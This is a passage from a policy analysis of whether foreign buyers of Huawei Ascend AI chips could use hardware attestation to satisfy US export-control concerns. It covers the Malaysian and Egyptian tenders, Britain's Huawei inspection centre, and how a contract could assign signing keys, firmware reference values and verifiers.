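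Some American concerns in Malaysia are about how the chips would be used. The Next Web, summarising Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that US officials were worried about Huawei equipment handling intelligence material, including information shared by other governments. The State Department also warned that authoritarian governments can manipulate untrusted suppliers. Attestation might reassure an intelligence officer a little if someone other than Huawei controlled the keys and had examined the firmware, but keeping the intelligence material off the machines would do more. Some on the American side were also frustrated that US companies had not had a fair chance at the tender, and no feature of a Huawei chip could address that complaint.

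### G42 removed its Chinese equipment

In the best-known case where a US partner reached terms with a buyer over its Chinese hardware, the buyer promised to remove it. G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, which drew the attention of American officials and members of Congress in 2023. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft announced its investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

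Microsoft and G42 did not publish their assurance agreement, so its exact terms on Chinese equipment are unknown. But G42 wanted advanced American chips and a large American partner, and it gave up Huawei before it got them, so the two were fairly clearly connected. The published terms of the later Gulf licences included no way for buyers to return to Chinese chips.

Removal has practical advantages for the US partner. An inspector can check it by walking through the building and comparing serial numbers, without relying on keys that Huawei made. It also leaves Huawei engineers no route to the American equipment in the same facility.

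G42 is only one case, and nobody could offer Microsoft an Ascend chip with outside attestation in 2023, so the outcome does not prove that Microsoft or Washington would have refused one. It does show that a buyer must convince its partner that verified use of Chinese chips is at least as safe as having none.

### Britain inspected Huawei for a decade

Britain offers the closest precedent for accepting Huawei equipment on the basis of technical checks. Huawei had supplied the country's telephone networks since the mid-2000s, and in November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and answered to British intelligence on security matters. They examined the hardware and source code of products intended for British networks and reported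 the weaknesses they found.

From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the centre's work every year. Its early reports were broadly reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security.

The 2019 report explained why. Inspectors found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in software for a 4G base station. The copies came from four versions, some old and known to be vulnerable. A later release cut the number of copies to six. The same software made more than 600 calls to unsafe versions of one family of memory-copying functions, about 11 percent of all calls to that family, although safe versions were available. During 2018 the centre told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.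 The board concluded that Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. It attributed the defects to poor engineering, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

Another finding that bears directly on attestation is that Huawei's process for building software was so irregular that compiling the same source code twice did not reliably give the same result. The inspectors read source code, but a base station runs a compiled program, so they needed to know that the program came from that code. By 2019, after long joint effort, the centre and Huawei could rebuild one product to match the version Huawei distributed, but no British operator had yet installed it.

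An attestable Ascend chip would raise the same problem. The chip could sign an accurate hash of its firmware, and the verifier could match it to the reference value, without anyone outside Huawei knowing what the firmware does. To find out, an independent laboratory would have to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash. Britain found this hard even for one product, despite having security-cleared staff, years of access and a vendor keen to keep its customers.

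Inspection did support conditional approval for a long time. In January 2020, after those critical reports, the British government classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor but still let it supply up to 35 percent of the outer parts of 5G networks. It barred Huawei from the core, which handles a network's most sensitive functions.

The policy changed six months later because of an American rule. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, so Huawei had to find new chips and suppliers. The NCSC advised that it could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future Huawei 5G equipment. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions that year would cost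 up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The NCSC's confidence had rested on knowing Huawei's products, and the sanctions forced Huawei to change them faster than anyone could evaluate them. The NCSC did not say that the centre had failed or had caught Huawei spying. Ministers also faced pressure from Washington and from their own members of parliament, so the technical reason was probably not the only one. Huawei's AI chips present the same difficulty today, because Huawei works around restrictions on manufacturing tools and changes components as supplies allow, and each new version would need fresh evaluation. In its Ascend guidance, BIS also relies on a version of the May 2020 rule as one of its two grounds for jurisdiction.

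Britain's experience is weaker evidence on other points. The centre looked for flaws in equipment, whereas a US partner would want to know where an Ascend chip is and what it runs, which is partly a narrower task. Bad firmware would also do less damage in an isolated hall of AI chips than in a 5G network, which carries a whole country's calls and data. Finally, Britain was judging equipment for its own networks, and Washington never had to decide formally whether to trust the centre's findings.

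### The case for a conditional yes

The argument for accepting verified Chinese chips assumes that American pressure might fail. Suppose Malaysia signs a contract and Huawei delivers. Washington could punish Malaysia, but that would hurt American cloud companies with large data centres there and might push the country closer to China. If Washington did nothing, it would know little about the new Ascend site. An agreement with regular signed reports would at least let it confirm that the chips had stayed in place and that nobody had replaced the approved firmware. It might also learn something about Huawei's exports that it would otherwise have to find out another way.

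Washington has made compromises like this before. When it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it also issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep supporting existing Huawei networks, including those of rural American carriers, and share security research with Huawei. This limited licence, which BIS renewed until August 2020, covered dealings that would have been disruptive to stop at once. In January 2026, BIS also moved to case-by-case review for sales of some advanced American chips to China (BIS, 2026), so it is used to conditional approval even when dealing with China. Unlike a Huawei sale to Malaysia, however, those sales earn money for American companies.

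The premise that Washington cannot stop the sales is still unproven. When TNW reported the Egyptian bid in August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. The State Department tried to organise a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and Washington had responded with one by September, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). After US complaints, Malaysia's government discussed a second tender that would let Nvidia compete more directly. As long as warnings and counter-offers keep Huawei's exports near zero, American officials have little reason to settle for supervising them.

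Those methods may become less effective over time. American companies have not usually prioritized countries such as Egypt, and TNW reported that the American AI Exports Program had produced no deals in its first year. If ten governments were running Ascend chips by 2028, it would be hard to enforce a policy that treated them all as violators, and officials might start to value information about the chips more than a ban they could not apply.

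### What the rule would have to say

BIS could not write a new licence exception, because exceptions do not apply under GP10. It would need a separate authorisation for dealings with a defined group of Chinese chips. The regulations contain a rough model in BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a section on goods that may have reached Libya illegally. It restates GP10 and confirms that the prohibition also binds foreign third parties. But BIS wrote those terms after Washington had eased its embargo on Libya, whereas an authorisation for Chinese chips would run while policy towards Huawei stayed hostile.

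The enforcement office should not make the decision alone, since there is no particular reason to expect it to be good at judging cryptographic evidence. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance for American chips. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and network security and accept on-site reviews, and a committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided. The same departments could judge an Ascend site. The applicant should be the buyer's government or data-centre operator, since BIS would be very unlikely to authorise Huawei itself.

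A serious application would probably need to include:

- a list of every chip by serial number, with its certificate, and an agreement to report any that fail or leave the site;
- an independent laboratory's finding that it had compiled the firmware from source and obtained the same hash the chips report;
- evidence of who made and held the factory keys, and a verifier that neither Huawei nor the buyer controls alone;
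- regular location checks, with unannounced visits when chips stop answering;
- separation from American equipment and from shared intelligence, and a list of customers with their owners.

BIS would also want an expiry date and a limit on the size of each site. If it borrowed the threshold of 12 million units of processing performance from its November 2026 data-centre rule, a site could hold about 1,500 Ascend 950DTs. That would cover the training cluster in Huawei's Egyptian offer but not the whole order.

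A workable authorisation has to overlook how the chip was made in return for evidence about how people use it. The present guidance depends on how the chips were made, so this would excuse the suspected violation. But if the authorisation required Huawei to name the factories and machines behind its chips, Washington could use the answer to cut them off, and Huawei would be foolish to agree.

### Why supporters of export controls would object

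Nobody seems to have put this proposal to supporters of the controls, but their objections are easy to predict. An authorisation would reward Huawei for chips that BIS believes it made illegally. It would also lower the legal risk that now deters buyers, so it might cause new exports when Washington meant only to supervise existing ones. Supporters would add that Huawei could use revenue and experience from foreign customers to improve its next chips.

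The point about revenue is partly offset by Huawei's limited production, because each chip it exports is one that Chinese AI companies cannot use. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are about 0.13% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the effect would be negligible either way for now. This argument for exports would weaken if Huawei's output grew to meet demand at home.

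The objection about competition is harder to answer. Lichtenbaum says the guidance is meant to deter companies from choosing Chinese chips over American ones. An Ascend chip with trustworthy attestation and US government approval would compete better with Nvidia's chips. Officials mainly concerned about diversion or misuse might accept the stronger competition, but those mainly concerned about American market share would prefer that Huawei's chips stay hard to trust.

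BIS could take a smaller step first without conceding any of this. It already tolerates technical analysis of single chips, and it could say in writing that this includes testing an Ascend chip's attestation and publishing the results. The statement would not make a purchase legal, but the tests would show American officials whether there was anything worth authorising. A buyer in talks with Washington could ask for the statement before asking Huawei for attestation. Without it, the chance that Washington would authorise a verified Ascend site within the next two years looks closer to 10 percent than to the 70 percent used earlier as an illustration.

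## What foreign buyers have asked Chinese vendors for so far

No foreign buyer is known to have asked a Chinese vendor for an AI chip that can prove its location or use to an outside party. All the reported offers since mid-2025 came from Huawei, and by the end of August 2026 nobody had confirmed any export of Ascend chips. Buyers who explained their interest mainly cited control over national data, and outside analysts added price, financing and speed.

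Most of the evidence comes from Bloomberg articles that rely on unnamed officials and leaked documents, and no full tender specification for these purchases appears to be public. An annex could contain a clause about signed firmware reports that no journalist mentioned. But if Malaysia or Egypt had offered to let Washington verify its Ascend chips, the press would probably have reported it, because US officials were objecting to the purchases and people on several sides were talking to reporters.

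### The Gulf and Thailand

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives, that Huawei had approached possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei was offering low thousands of the Ascend 910B, an older chip. It was keeping the better 910C for Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips. Foreign customers could only use the 910C remotely, through a Chinese system, CloudMatrix 384.

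The offer was small by Gulf standards. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently made deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, so 2,000 Ascend chips would have added about 0.2 percent to the number of chips, and less to the computing power. Possible customers in the UAE, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, showed no interest. One person told Bloomberg that talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority were "advanced", though a Saudi state-backed AI fund had said it would divest from China if the United States asked. The state of the Thai talks was unclear.

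None of the three approaches is known to have led to a sale. Huawei seems to have started the conversations itself, so the customers may never have written a list of requirements. Customers who were offered small numbers of a vendor's second-best chip were also in a poor position to ask for new features.

### Malaysia's two attempts

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's main AI chips by 2026. The government distanced itself from the announcement a day later, as Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025) reported. The project belonged to Skyvast, a private Malaysian company, which planned the deployment with Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm.

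Teo defended the project on grounds of independence, saying Malaysia no longer needed overseas clouds or data centres because local people now developed and managed everything from the servers to the AI agents, according to TrendForce (2025). Wccftech's *Malaysia becomes the first nation outside of China to deploy Huawei Ascend* quoted a similar promise that Malaysians would store, manage and use the data themselves.

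Malaysia's trade and investment ministry then said that the project was private and that any public AI infrastructure would need legal, operational and reputational due diligence (Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025)). No other official in these cases came closer to demanding assurance about Huawei equipment. The due diligence concerned the country's own exposure, and lawyers and auditors could have done it without a signature from a chip.

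It is still unclear whether any of the chips arrived. Press reports cited by TrendForce described a working Skyvast system on a server with eight Ascend chips. According to Developing Telecoms, Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any, although it had signed a memorandum with Skyvast. Both accounts could be true if another company supplied the server.

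In September 2026 the Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) AI programme meant to give the country greater control over national data, according to the Bloomberg article in Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The system would hold military and intelligence material as well as ordinary government records. The chip under evaluation was the 910C, one of the three that BIS had named in its warning. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company that had won a public tender to operate the system, already uses Huawei technology in its cloud but runs its current AI service on Nvidia chips.

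Reports disagree about why Malaysia chose Huawei. The Next Web attributes the choice to concerns about data and explicitly rules out price. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had complained about the Cloud Act, a US law that lets courts make American technology companies hand over data they hold abroad. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) instead points to steep discounts from Huawei during a global memory shortage. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that Malaysia saw the decision as purely commercial.

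The Cloud Act is a weak reason to prefer Huawei chips to Nvidia chips, because it applies to data that an American company controls, and a chip maker does not normally control the data on a chip it has sold. Malaysia had already dealt with most of the problem by choosing Telekom Malaysia instead of an American cloud company to run the system. Discounts, Telekom Malaysia's familiarity with Huawei and fear of future US licence decisions would all explain the choice of chip better.

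Malaysia's government had not announced a supplier as of 8 September, Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, and there has been no public sign of one since. Malaysia also kept American options open. In July, two of its agencies signed a memorandum with IBM to explore cooperation on sovereign AI and quantum computing (IBM, 2026), and officials from its national security council were due in Washington in September. An offer of verified use could have come up there, but neither government has published an account of the talks.

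### Egypt's tender

Egypt is the clearest case because its government issued a tender and Huawei answered with a detailed 102-page proposal, which Bloomberg obtained in August 2026. Huawei proposed dividing 2,008 Ascend chips between a cloud for training models and two smaller clusters for running finished ones, and promised to build everything in 12 months. Its partner was iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and surveillance company that has been on the US Entity List since 2019.

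The applications are unusually sensitive. They include recognising vehicles and people and matching them against a national population database, TNW reported. The military would also use the data centres, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips*.

Nobody has published the price of Huawei's offer to Egypt. In *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, Adeli (2026), a commentator on American policy in the Middle East, thought the offer was attractive because Egypt needed computing quickly and Huawei would probably be cheaper than an American supplier. *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, from theCUBE Research, argues that finance was decisive. Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad and has doubled its currency swap line with China, so it could pay a Chinese supplier with fewer dollars. The article also cites a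 Wall Street Journal estimate that Chinese state banks had made over $30 billion in credit available to Huawei's customers, which analysts said let Huawei undercut rivals by about 30 percent. Huawei disputes the newspaper's wider estimate of its state support.

These are outsiders' views of what Egypt wanted. The government has not explained how it would score the bids, and Huawei's promise to deliver in 12 months shows what Huawei thought would win.

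In September, after Washington had made its rival offer, Egypt's communications minister met a group of American data-centre developers, and the government soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre using Nvidia technology, as Lee reported. This may not have settled the tender, though Lee treats it as an American victory. The tender's 2,008 chips would need only about six megawatts by the Gulf standard of 35,000 Nvidia chips to 100 megawatts, and Egypt could buy both. Egypt had named no winner when Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) covered the bid on 27 August, and no award has been made public since.

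The analyst in theCUBE wrote that neither bidder would restrict how Egypt used the system. However, Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether Washington would limit uses of the technology it supplied. If it did, Egypt might have to prove something about its American chips, but the Huawei system could still run without foreign supervision.

### Latin America, Huawei's cloud and Europe

Huawei may offer its AI chips in Latin America, but no buyer there is known. In June 2026 Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in the region, said Huawei was studying whether to use Ascend 950 chips in its services there. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported that Chen gave no timeline and said the chips were still in the early stages of deployment in China.

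Brazil deserves the closest attention. TNW reports that it is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American, and since November it has been on the BIS list of countries that need licences for advanced American chips. Its government could plausibly have to answer American questions about the Chinese machine, though there is no sign yet that anyone has asked.

Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after its launch in China. It advertises the service's reliability and speed, saying the system can keep a training job going for 40 days, recover from a fault within 10 minutes and process 20 percent more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the previous generation. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) does not mention attestation, or name any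 customers or the countries where the chips are.

A government that buys 2,000 chips can refuse delivery if they lack a feature, while a cloud customer usually accepts the service as offered and can leave when the contract ends. Cloud customers do have a commercial reason to want attestation, because they process private data on machines that someone else operates. If foreign companies began asking Huawei Cloud to prove that its staff could not read their data, Huawei would need much of the same technology that an outside verifier would use. But these customers would want protection from Huawei and would have no interest in telling Washington how they used the chips.

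The reported prospective buyers are in the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, with none known in Europe. A European company could have tested Ascend chips quietly, but no European government is known to have invited or received a Huawei bid for AI computing. The EU's proposal to exclude high-risk suppliers from critical sectors makes a public tender open to Huawei less likely.

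### What buyers are known to have wanted

The table separates what buyers stated from what analysts inferred. "Unknown" means that no public report gives the buyer's position.

| Case | Price and finance | Delivery time | Control over data | Freedom from US conditions | Security proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
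| Malaysia, 2025 | Unknown | 3,000 chips by 2026 | Stated aim | Stated wish to avoid overseas clouds | General due diligence, after the retreat |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Huawei discounts, according to Semafor | Unknown | Main stated aim | Anwar objected to the Cloud Act | None reported |
| Egypt, 2026 | Probably decisive, according to theCUBE | 12 months, offered by Huawei | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
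| Latin America and Huawei's overseas cloud, 2026 | No known buyer | No known buyer | No known buyer | No known buyer | None reported |

Other purchases from Chinese technology companies suggest further motives. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that North African governments saw Chinese digital projects as a way to build their own digital economies and create skilled jobs for unemployed graduates. Huawei has run a public cloud region in Egypt since 2024 and trained 10,000 developers there, according to theCUBE. A ministry that values those benefits may use its bargaining power to get training and local partners before raising firmware.

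### Control over data and proof for outsiders

Malaysia has said it wants control over its own data, but that is not a demand for attestable chips. A government trying to protect its data wants as little information as possible to leave the country, whereas using attestation to satisfy a foreign partner means regularly sending some out. The difference matters most for military and intelligence systems, which Malaysia's programme and Huawei's Egyptian proposal both include. A defence ministry would not welcome a chip that reported its status to another government, even if the report revealed nothing about the data.

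The same hardware could still serve both purposes. If Telekom Malaysia ran the verifier itself, it would send each Ascend chip a fresh random number, check the signature on the reply and compare the firmware's hash with an approved value. It would then know whether anyone, including Huawei, had replaced the firmware. An American partner that received only a copy of the result would have to trust Telekom Malaysia to have sent a fresh number and reported the answer honestly. To avoid relying on that trust, the partner would have to send its own random number or share control of the verifier. Adding a second party would be a small technical change, but it would give a foreign party oversight of a system meant for national control.

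Buyers have some reason to want their own proof about Huawei equipment. In 2018 Le Monde reported that the African Union's headquarters, which Huawei had equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. An analyst in theCUBE notes that all the parties denied it and that nobody publicly confirmed how it would have worked. The analyst advises governments to hold their own encryption keys, use their own operators and own the audit records, and says neither side in Egypt was offering these safeguards. The analyst's company sells sovereignty assessments, but this advice is the closest thing to a buyer's case for attestation in the public discussion of these deals.

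A request of this kind would be the most natural way to get attestation into a Huawei contract. The buyer could justify it at home as protection against the supplier, without mentioning Washington. The buyer could decide separately, at a later point, whether to share the attestation reports with a US partner.

### Huawei's bids as leverage over Washington

So far these purchases have put more visible pressure on Washington than on Huawei. Huawei's bid in Egypt drew an American counter-offer, and Malaysia's interest in the 910C was followed by talk of a second tender. Egypt's Nvidia project may have been under way before the Huawei bid became public, so it can't be attributed entirely to the bid. Still, competing offers improve a buyer's position.

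In 2025, Bloomberg reported, American officials disagreed about how much to concede in response to Huawei's approaches to the Gulf. Some argued for approving American chip sales quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers. Others replied that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips, so the United States could take its time and attach stronger security conditions.

A buyer that mainly wants better terms from Washington has little reason to ask for an attestable Ascend chip, because it gains from American alarm about Huawei and a promise of verified use would reduce that alarm. A buyer that actually intends to install the chips might benefit from calming Washington. It is hard for outsiders to tell the two kinds of buyer apart until someone signs a contract.

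### Would buyers prefer chips that cannot be tracked?

American tracking rules could even create demand for chips without attestation. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department chose regular location checks, every exported Nvidia chip might have to answer signed challenges. Some buyers would dislike giving a foreign government their chips' locations. An Ascend chip with no reporting function would have an advantage with those buyers, which Huawei would give up if it added the function at another customer's request.

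The Trump administration acted on a broader form of this worry when it dropped the Biden-era plan for worldwide chip controls, partly to avoid handing markets to Huawei, according to TNW. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued after Malaysia's 2025 announcement that the United States had limited time to establish itself in such markets (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). His argument supports the tracking hypothesis only if buyers mind being monitored as much as they mind being refused a chip, and nobody has shown that they do.

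None of the foreign officials quoted in these cases named chip tracking as a reason to consider Huawei. Anwar objected to the Cloud Act, which does not cover hardware tracking. The analyst in theCUBE listed the Act and the risk that Washington might revoke a licence as the drawbacks of buying American. The UAE accepted American conditions and showed no interest in the 910B.

Huawei does not seem to be using the absence of tracking as a selling point either. At a data-centre event in Egypt, its executives promoted large clusters and a complete range of products from chips to buildings, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit*. Its advertising for its overseas cloud service is about uptime and speed. Salespeople may mention the absence of tracking in private, where it would be safer to discuss how to avoid American supervision.

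It may be too early for the effect to show. No US law yet requires exported chips to report their location, and Nvidia's monitoring service is optional, so customers have little tracking to avoid. November's licence rule is a better test because it took effect after Malaysia had started evaluating the 910C. Malaysia's immediate public response was cautious. Its trade minister asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the limits on providing data-centre services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). The government did not say that the rule made Huawei more attractive, although it could still conclude that.

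Ordinary commercial data centres would gain little by buying Ascend chips to avoid tracking. They would avoid a reporting duty but risk breaking General Prohibition 10, and their chips would be slower. Ascend chips would appeal more to armed forces, intelligence agencies and police, which value secrecy and can more easily accept American displeasure. These customers are also the least likely to let a foreign verifier query their machines.

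A tender that barred chips from contacting servers abroad would be the first direct sign of this preference. It would exclude an Nvidia chip that had to report to an American server, and also an Ascend chip built to satisfy an American partner, unless that partner agreed to put its verifier in the buyer's country.

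## How to write attestation into a purchase and check that it is met

A buyer that wants attestable Ascend chips can start from features Huawei already advertises. Most of the drafting effort should go into making the attestation results believable to a US partner that does not trust Huawei.

### What Chinese chips offer now

Huawei (2025) describes most of what attestation requires in a white paper on computing security. According to the company, Ascend chips have a built-in root of trust and support secure boot, so a chip starts only if its firmware carries a valid signature. They also support DICE, a standard way of tying a chip's keys to its firmware. While running, an Ascend chip can measure its own software and produce a report of its identity and security status for someone elsewhere to check. This approach, which Huawei presents as a product feature, is similar to the *Ascend-CC*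 research design.

In the chapter on Ascend, which it published before the Ascend 950 went on sale, Huawei does not name any models, explain who issues the chips' certificates or describe the format of the reports. In a notice at the front of the document, it warns that a customer gets only the features in its contract and that the document comes "AS IS", without warranties. A buyer who wants attestation therefore has to write it into the contract.

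Huawei says that some of the firmware involved, including its boot code, has passed Common Criteria evaluation at levels EAL4 and 5+. Under this international scheme, a licensed laboratory tests a product against a security target, a document the vendor normally writes, as Huawei (2020) did for BaseBIOS, part of its boot firmware. A certificate is good evidence that outsiders would struggle to subvert the boot code. But the evaluation normally assumes that the vendor is honest, and an American partner would want that assumption tested.

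Huawei's cloud service already attests isolated programs on ordinary servers. Each Huawei Cloud deployment has its own certificate authority, the system that signs certificates. Under the procedure in Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation*, Huawei's key-management service checks a program's report before decrypting any data for it, so Huawei both issues the certificates and judges the result. In the same white paper, Huawei criticises cloud providers whose privacy promises nobody can independently verify, and a buyer could quote that passage in negotiations.

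Chinese products often use the national cryptographic standards SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. According to *Hardware RoT*, a Huawei page about its Kunpeng server processors, the company's server management software also supports the Trusted Cryptography Module, China's counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module found in most business computers. These standards are a small obstacle for a foreign verifier, because the algorithms are public and available in common software libraries such as OpenSSL. The contract only has to specify which ones the chips will use.

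Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* argues that trusted computing should move from passive measurement to active control, in which the system intervenes against untrusted software. A buyer who wants only reports should say so in the contract, since a chip that can block software might also give its maker a way to stop the buyer's work.

Among the other Chinese vendors, Hygon has the closest equivalent. Its server processors can attest encrypted virtual machines, using a certificate chain that ends in Hygon's own root key. The processors are derived from an AMD generation that let a server's owner countersign the machine's key. A buyer could ask whether Hygon has kept that option. It is unclear how far the AI accelerators from Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame support attestation. A buyer could use a tender to ask all these vendors the same questions and require a demonstration.

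### Nvidia's service as a model

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most developed service of this kind for AI chips. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs the check daily or on demand, free of charge. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but does not attest them.

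The service was optional for everyone until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and BIS audits use its records. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

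Nvidia's technical description explains the integrity check but not how the service locates a chip. The Decoder likens the accuracy of Nvidia's delay-based estimates to that of other internet-based location services, so the estimates can probably tell countries apart but not buildings.

An operator with both Nvidia and Huawei chips could give Huawei a copy of the records it files for its Nvidia hall and ask for the same kind of records. But the operator should not let Huawei control every step, as Nvidia does. Washington can accept Nvidia's control because Nvidia is an American company that American courts can punish.

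### Who holds the signing keys

Suppose 20 of the 2,008 chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid were moved to another country. Someone with access to Huawei's certificate-signing key could create 20 new keys, certify them under the missing chips' serial numbers and load them onto an ordinary server in Cairo. The server would answer every challenge with a valid signature, and the verifier would pass all 20 because its only test of authenticity is whether Huawei has certified the key. A certificate chain that ends in a key only Huawei controls therefore proves little to a third party.

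Buyers of Intel and AMD processors face the same problem. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, observes that attestation on these processors ties customers to the vendors' roots of trust, and asks whether customers could partly separate attestation from those roots. A buyer of Ascend chips has three main ways to do this.

**Independent certification.** An outside laboratory could watch Huawei put keys into the chips and confirm that no copy leaves. The safest method is for each chip to generate its own private key internally, so that Huawei sees only the public half. On Kunpeng processors, Huawei writes the root key into one-time programmable memory, but its description doesn't make clear whether equipment outside the chip creates the key first. If so, someone could keep a copy. Observers might need access only to the station that loads the keys. Huawei might accept that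 more readily than visits to the factories that make the silicon, which it has reason to hide because of American sanctions. The laboratory's finding would cover only the batches it watched.

**Buyer-held keys.** The buyer can add its own certificate to each chip on delivery. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card offers a precedent, since it stores the factory certificate chain in one slot and leaves others free for customers' chains, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. For an Ascend order, each chip would generate a new key pair in front of the buyer's staff and an observer from the US partner, and the buyer's certificate authority would sign the public key. Later reports would show that they came from a chip physically present that day, and Huawei could not certify a replacement alone.

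Huawei would have to add this to its firmware. Huawei's *Configuring Certificates* shows that Ascend servers can already import certificates for encrypted connections to a key-management service, but that is a simpler job. The method also assumes that no one can predict the keys the chip generates, but a hidden flaw could let the chip's designer do so.

**Sampling for laboratory tests.** A laboratory can take a few chips apart to look for hidden functions and weak key generation. Because all the chips share a design, testing ten might reveal a flaw in the whole order, but it would probably miss a handful of altered chips. BIS already tolerates this analysis, so a buyer could start it before settling the larger legal question.

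Buyer-held keys give the most protection for the money, and the contract should keep Huawei's certificate alongside the buyer's. A forger would then need the cooperation of both, or a flaw in the chip. Huawei's plan to spread its cloud's trust over several roots of trust protects outsiders less. It is meant to limit the damage if one root fails, but Huawei would still control all of them unless it gave the customer control of one.

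### Who publishes the approved firmware values

The simplest arrangement is for Huawei to publish the hash of each firmware version, as Nvidia does for its chips. Huawei knows first when a version changes, so it can publish the new hash sooner than anyone else could. But a matching hash shows only that the chip runs what Huawei released, not what that firmware does. Huawei's Ascend Cert tool, which checks the digital signatures on software packages and updates the list of revoked certificates (Huawei), has the same limit.

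Publishing the firmware as open source would let anyone compile it and compare the result. Huawei would probably resist, since much of a chip's performance depends on its software. As a compromise, an independent laboratory could read the code under a confidentiality agreement, compile it and countersign the hash only if it matches. British inspectors struggled for a long time to reproduce a single Huawei product, so a buyer should at first limit this requirement to the boot code and the firmware that measures and signs. That code is much smaller than the full AI software, and the attestation reports depend on it.

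The main practical difficulty is that Huawei will sometimes release an update before the laboratory has approved it, and an operator who installs it may be unable to return to the approved version. Huawei Cloud's *Before You Start* warns users of its Ascend servers that they can reinstall only a driver or firmware version no older than the current one. The operator should therefore wait for approval before installing any update. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a 30-day wait could leave a known vulnerability open. The verifier could accept such a fix provisionally for two weeks while the laboratory examines it.

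If Huawei's chips reported their measurements through SPDM and Huawei supplied the reference values in CoRIM, the buyer could adapt existing verifier software. SPDM is an industry standard for querying a device's identity and firmware. Nvidia's network equipment uses it to report measurements, and it allows the Chinese SM2 and SM3 algorithms. CoRIM is a common format for reference values, described in NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

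### Who runs the verifier and what the US partner sees

Checking a signature takes only public information, so the buyer and its partner can each run their own verifier on the same attestation report.

The buyer and the partner both need to know that the report is fresh. Each could choose a random number, and the chip could sign a hash of the two, so that neither side could prepare an answer in advance. The buyer could keep its verifier inside the country, which would suit a government worried about control over its data. Huawei would have to supply the certificates and revocation lists as files so that neither verifier has to contact a Huawei server.

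Separate verifiers cost a little more to maintain than a single one. But a single verifier would either require the partner to trust someone else's results or put a national computing project under the oversight of a foreign office. Under the broad reading of General Prohibition 10, an American company would still need written permission from BIS before taking part.

The partner needs much less data than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects. That service gathers power use, temperature, utilisation and errors to help an operator run the machines, but the same data could reveal when a defence ministry is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting the privacy of chip owners among the unsolved problems of hardware mechanisms. The partner could receive the chip's certificate, the firmware hashes, the security settings, the two random numbers and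 the response time. It should get the original signed report, because a "pass" from the buyer is only another written assurance.

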